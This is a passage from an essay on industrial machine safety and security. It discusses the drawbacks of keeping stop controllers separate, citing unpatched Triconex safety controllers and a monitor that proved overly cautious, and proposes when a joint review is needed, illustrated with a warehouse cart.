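Separation also has drawbacks. Flaws remain in a controller that rarely changes, and some plants were still running older versions of the Triconex safety controller years after a repaired version came out. A simple monitor may also be too cautious to be useful, as the monitor without lane data was in the tests by Bansal and colleagues.

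These positions conflict less than they appear to, because one is about how people work and the other is about how they build the machine. A joint team can decide to keep the stop function small, separate and wired. The harder disagreement is over how often to review that decision. Safety engineers can often rely on an assessment until the machine or its use changes, but a newly discovered attack can invalidate a security assessment at any time.

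Reviewing the whole machine after every new flaw would be expensive, and the industry associations say people with the necessary security skills are already scarce. A narrower rule would require a joint review only when a flaw or an update could change what makes the machine stop, what keeps it from stopping, or who can restart it. For the warehouse cart, a flaw in the software that draws maps of deliveries could wait for the security team, but a flaw in the radio link that carries stop messages would need a joint review.
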